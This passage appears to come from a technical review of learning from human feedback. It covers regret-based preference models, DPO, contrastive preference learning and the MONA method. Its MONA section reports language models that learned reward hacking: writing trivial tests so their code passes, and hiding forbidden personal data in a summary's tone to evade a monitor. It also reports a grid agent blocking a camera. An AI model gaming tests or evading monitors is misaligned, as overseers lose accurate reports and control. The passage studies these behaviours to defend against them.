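| A: the robot walks from $s=4$ to $s=2$ | −2 | $-4 - (-2-2) = 0$ |
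| B: the robot walks from $s=2$ to $s=4$ | −2 | $-2 - (-2-4) = 4$ |

The summed-reward model gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The regret model gives clip A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.98$, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car heading for a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the car has lost nothing yet. The second has less regret because scraping the wall was the best the driver could do.

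Regret also distinguishes good decisions from good luck. A winning lottery ticket brings a high reward, but buying it may still have been a mistake. The regret model assumes that people judge the purchase and disregard the win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their instructions.

The regret model revives only part of the older interpretation of feedback. Like TAMER, it assumes that the person considers an action's later consequences. But it compares each action with the best one available, whereas COACH compares it with the agent's usual behaviour. The regret model therefore cannot explain why people praised the virtual dog that had improved.

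### What people chose

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with online workers, who compared clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road surface, gained 1 in cells with a coin, and lost 1 in cells with a roadblock. The workers saw the points as dollars and drove the van themselves before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

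They measured each model's fit by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to a person's answer:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the answer the person gave. Regret therefore predicted people's choices better, but left much about them unexplained. The researchers had designed the grid so that bad moves were easy to spot and the best route was hard to find, which made it a demanding test of a model that assumes people recognise optimal behaviour.

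A second, more direct analysis looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to choose the clip in which the van's situation had improved more (correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), which they would not have done if they had only added up dollars.

The researchers also learned reward functions from the human choices and worked out the best policy for each. With the full data or large parts of it, both models led to near-optimal driving. When the researchers split the data into 20 to 100 small sets, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, although the difference was not significant for the smallest sets. This comparison was fairly favorable to the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clips to help it. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

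The experiment supports the idea that people judge decisions, at least when they know the task. It cannot show whether their choices depend on the agent's current policy, because the clips did not come from a particular learner whose progress people could follow.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people do choose by regret, the standard method learns something other than a reward function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

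In the corridor, the regret model gives clip A log-odds of 4 over clip B. A program that assumes summed reward looks for a value $g_t$ for a step towards the door and $g_a$ for a step away, so that

$$2g_t - 2g_a = 4.$$

The values $g_t = 0$ and $g_a = -2$ fit and equal the optimal advantages. The hidden reward was −1 for both steps, so the program has learned which step is better but wrongly treats these values as the steps' rewards.

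This mistake is harmless if the values are exact. Stepping back and returning earns a total of −2, so the robot gains nothing by pacing. The best action in every state is worth 0, so future rewards add nothing if the robot acts well, and the discount factor doesn't change what it should do. The robot could just as well have picked the action with the highest value straight away, as a TAMER agent does.

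The exact advantages also have the form that Ng, Harada and Russell found to be safe. In the corridor, their condition allows extra rewards of +1 and −1, and adding these to the hidden reward of −1 gives 0 and −2. The learned values therefore combine the task reward with step-by-step feedback on which way the robot should go. In the researchers' simulations, Q-learning agents learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward.

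But $g_t = 1.5$ and $g_a = -0.5$ fit the choice equally well, because only the difference between them matters. With these values, stepping back and returning earns 1, so a robot that plans ahead at $\gamma = 1$ will pace forever. This is a positive circuit again, even though the trainer made sensible choices throughout. Shifting both values down instead can make an agent end a task that it should continue.

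In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared agents that summed the learned values with agents that took the highest one. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which agent did better by checking whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task called for the agent to finish. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

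One remedy is to let clips continue past the end of the task, where the reward is fixed at 0. Suppose the trainer compares two clips. In the first, the robot leaves and then rests, and in the second, it takes two steps towards the door. Neither contains a mistake, so a trainer who judges by regret finds them equally good. The program must satisfy $g_t + 0 = 2g_t$, which gives $g_t = 0$ and removes the loop. A trainer who judges by summed reward would prefer the first clip, and the program would correctly learn $g_t = -1$. In the simulations, such clips moved the best value in each state closer to 0 but not all the way.

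The 2023 study generated all its preferences from the regret model, so it shows what follows if people choose that way but adds no new evidence that they do.

#### What this implies for language models

When developers train a chatbot from comparisons, they usually treat a whole answer as a single action. They fit a score to people's choices between answers and train the model to raise the score of its next answer, without counting later turns of the conversation. This amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0 between turns, which is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because an answer can affect the rest of the conversation.

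Suppose a user asks a chatbot a vague question. The chatbot could guess what the user means, or it could ask, which helps little right away but leads to a better answer later. If raters scored only the immediate benefit, a myopic chatbot would learn to guess. If they instead judge by regret, asking gets the highest score immediately because it is the best move, so the developers' procedure and its discount factor are correct.

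Knox and colleagues point out that this interpretation leaves the code unchanged. It therefore explains why a myopic method might work, but it doesn't show that raters judge by regret. The interpretation matters more if developers add up scores over a conversation. A chatbot could then gain from keeping the user talking, for the same reason the corridor robot gained from pacing.

### Learning without a separate reward model

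If a comparison already contains information about which action is best, a program can use it to adjust the policy directly. Two methods from 2023 do this, but they start from different assumptions about the person making the comparisons.

#### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, begin with the regret model. They assume an agent that maximises reward while keeping its behaviour somewhat random, with a constant $\alpha$ that sets how random. For such an agent, a known result links the optimal advantage to the optimal policy:

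$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

They substitute this into the regret model, so the probability of choosing the first clip becomes

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma^1)}}{e^{S(\sigma^1)} + e^{S(\sigma^2)}}, \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

A clip's score is high if the policy is likely to take the actions in it. Training changes the policy until these scores predict people's choices, without a reward function or reinforcement learning.

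Suppose the corridor robot steps towards the door with probability 0.5 at every position, and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$. The formula then gives clips A and B equal chances of being chosen. If the trainer chooses A, the program can raise the predicted probability of that choice only by making steps towards the door more likely. If the probability of stepping towards the door rises to 0.8, the predicted chance of choosing A becomes $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2) \approx 0.94$.

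The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the program cannot raise the value of every action by the same amount. This constraint removes the arbitrary constant that could make the robot pace.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, using artificial choices generated from regret. When the input was a description of the scene and there was one comparison for every two clips, the method did better than the others on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it did about as well as a method that learned a reward function first, but it trained 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

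They also used real human choices about two simulated walking robots. The scores below are higher for better performance, and the two comparison methods both learn a reward function:

| Robot and number of human comparisons | Contrastive preference learning | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 100 | 109 | 100 | 110 |
| Walker, 500 | 48 | 72 | 77 |
| Hopper, 100 | 109 | 89 | 87 |
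| Hopper, 500 | 72 | 60 | 79 |

The results are mixed. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the method scored poorly on Walker because a single person made those choices using rules planned in advance, which may not match regret. If so, the method is sensitive to how people judge. Using it also requires knowing how heavily the person discounts the future, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be hard to find out.

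The regret model is still used. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning and repeats the objection that summed reward is a poor model of human preferences.

#### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual assumption that a hidden reward determines which of two answers people prefer. Developers normally train a language model to maximise a learned reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the best policy for this objective is

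$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ would take a great deal of computation, but it is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels out of the comparison. The predicted choice then depends only on how much more or less likely each answer is than it was under the reference model. For example, let $\beta = 1$, and suppose training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other. The scores differ by $\log 4$, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$.

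Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model so that its predictions of which answer people prefer fit their actual choices. Its updates are larger when the model ranks two answers the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as effective as fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning.

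*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as removing the need for explicit reward modelling. A developer can still compute an implicit reward from the finished policy with the formula above.

#### In what sense these methods judge the policy

In both contrastive preference learning and DPO, a choice changes the policy directly, much as a "right" or "wrong" label does in policy shaping. Contrastive preference learning, unlike DPO, also treats the person's choice as a judgement of decisions. DPO scores an answer by comparing the new policy with an older one, but only because developers want to limit how far the model moves from the older one.

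The mathematics of the two methods is nevertheless close. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of theirs, in which each clip is a single action and both clips begin in the same state. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, then treated each token, a word or part of a word, as a separate action. They showed that DPO's score for a token is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

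which is an optimal advantage. It is also a reward plus the kind of potential-based term that leaves the best policy unchanged.

Comparisons between two complete answers to the same question cannot show whether a person judges by regret or by summed reward. Knox and colleagues noted in 2022 that the two models make identical predictions when both clips start in the same state, every action has a certain outcome, and both clips run to the end of the task. The starting values are then equal and no reward follows the end, so the clips' regrets differ only by their summed rewards. The models make different predictions for a turn in the middle of a conversation, or for a robot clip that stops before the task is over.

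COACH assumes that people's judgements change as the agent improves, but none of these methods do. They fit one policy to a fixed set of choices and give old choices the same weight as new ones.

### One reward behind every signal

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, defend the opposite view, that almost everything a person does to guide a robot is evidence about one underlying reward. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, some of which the robot never sees. A rule $\psi$ translates each option $c$ into robot behaviour, and the person tends to choose the option whose behaviour has the higher reward:

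$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In a comparison, the options are the two clips. When a person switches a robot off, the options are to switch it off or let it continue, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than standing still. When a person gives a verbal order, the options are the things they could have said.

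For reward and punishment, Jeon and colleagues use MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that feedback depends on what the agent has been doing. A reward stands for what the robot did, and a punishment stands for what the person had expected it to do. The probability of a reward is therefore

$$P(+1) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\text{done})}}{e^{\beta r(\text{done})} + e^{\beta r(\text{expected})}}.$$

In this example, bad, alright and good walks by the virtual dog have fixed rewards of 0, 5 and 10, and $\beta = 0.5$. An alright walk earns praise with probability 0.92 if the trainer expected a bad walk, 0.5 if they expected an alright one, and 0.08 if they expected a good one. The likely feedback therefore changes from praise to punishment as the trainer's expectations rise, even though the reward function stays the same.

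Policy-dependent feedback is therefore consistent with one underlying reward. But it shows that it is wrong to treat the trainer's number as that reward, as the earliest agents did, and that a better model of the trainer is needed.

Such a model could even make feedback that changes more informative. Suppose the corridor trainer praises the robot for crawling to the door when it usually turns back, and later punishes it for crawling when it usually walks. A TAMER agent receives +1 and −1 for the same action and learns little. An agent that knows what the trainer expected can infer that walking is better than crawling, and crawling better than turning back. It could then use the inferred reward to plan, which COACH cannot do.

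However, the robot cannot observe what the trainer expects. If the trainer expects the dog to repeat its last performance, the formula predicts even odds of praise for the dog whose performance stayed alright, but people punished that dog. The formula fits if people expected the dog to have improved by then. This is plausible, but a designer who can choose the expectation after seeing the feedback could explain almost any result. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a robot may infer the wrong reward if it is wrong about an unseen set of options.

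It would also be hard to infer the right goal from some feedback. A robot that treated the garden teachers' praise for any step onto the path as evidence about a reward would conclude that being on the path was valuable in itself. Jeon and colleagues do not claim that their formula covers every kind of feedback.

#### Live feedback in recent work

Recent work has focused more on how much information a signal gives the agent than on whether the signal's meaning changes. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) compared good-or-bad scores with corrections such as "more to the left". A network trained to predict the corrections then guided a reinforcement learning agent's exploration.

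In a simulated game of billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the agent's training by about a third, and achieving the same gain with scores took five times as many labels. In a navigation task for a four-legged robot, 350 to 500 corrections were enough, compared with almost ten times as many scores. Demonstrations required even fewer labels in the navigation task, only 50 to 100.

Programs gave the feedback in these comparisons, and people took part only in a final test on a real robot. A program that always compares an action with the same good policy has a fixed standard, so the experiment doesn't cover trainers who expect more as the agent improves. The advantage of corrections might be smaller with people, who can misjudge which direction to correct in, or larger if their scores are inconsistent.

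*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) places live human feedback and reward models learned from preferences in one framework, among twelve families of methods that use changing signals. The review describes feedback as shifting during training and lists how fast a reward can change before the learner becomes unstable as an unsolved problem. It compares existing methods and does not repeat MacGlashan and colleagues' test on human trainers.

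### Far-sighted approval, one step at a time

TAMER's designers set $\gamma$ to 0 because they believed that trainers had already looked ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, chose the same setting for safety. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, who may be a person or a program, rates how useful each action seems for the future, and the agent chooses

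$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive at later steps.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes one action so that a later, undesired action will be rewarded. Ordinary training can teach an agent such a plan even if the overseer never notices it, because the later reward raises the value of the earlier action. With MONA, the earlier action has to earn approval by itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later states and rewards, although it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action.

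They cite the work on myopic learning from human reward as complementary and say that it did not focus on reward hacking. But the pacing robot fits their definition of reward hacking well, because the step back earns no reward by itself and increases the total only together with the steps that follow. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 stops both the pacing and the reward hacking they define.

#### Three experiments

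Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards in three tasks. The two methods differed only in whether later rewards could affect earlier actions.

In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another for code that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as several tests with the same answer, which made the second reward easy to earn. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

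In the second, a language model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The summary was supposed to leave out one piece of personal information, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey the information through the tone of the summary, without alerting the monitor. The MONA model did not learn to do this, and it made decisions about as well as possible without that information.

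The third was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into the hole, and a camera was then meant to end the episode. An agent that looked far enough ahead used one box to block the camera's view and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The researchers also used the grid to vary the quality of the overseer's foresight by adding noise to the approval. With noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon that was long enough for the task but too short for the trick. A designer could therefore use a moderate horizon instead of 0, but would have to know at what horizon the trick becomes possible.

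#### The shared cost

An agent trained with MONA or TAMER cannot learn a long plan whose first steps look bad to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. TAMER's designers saw this limit as a drawback, but it is part of MONA's purpose, since a plan that nobody understands may also be harmful.

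MONA also restricts what the overseer may take into account. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the result a frozen copy of the model achieved when it continued from the summary. The summaries again carried hidden information, because those that did led to better results. Approval therefore has to reflect whether an action looks sensible before its results are known. A TAMER trainer does not strictly meet this condition, because they respond after seeing at least the start of the outcome.

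The method does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that printed the expected answer to each test. Nor would the method stop a chatbot from flattering its user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect, provided that designers keep each step small enough to judge. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems because they thought better monitoring would be enough. They intended it for later systems whose plans people could no longer check.
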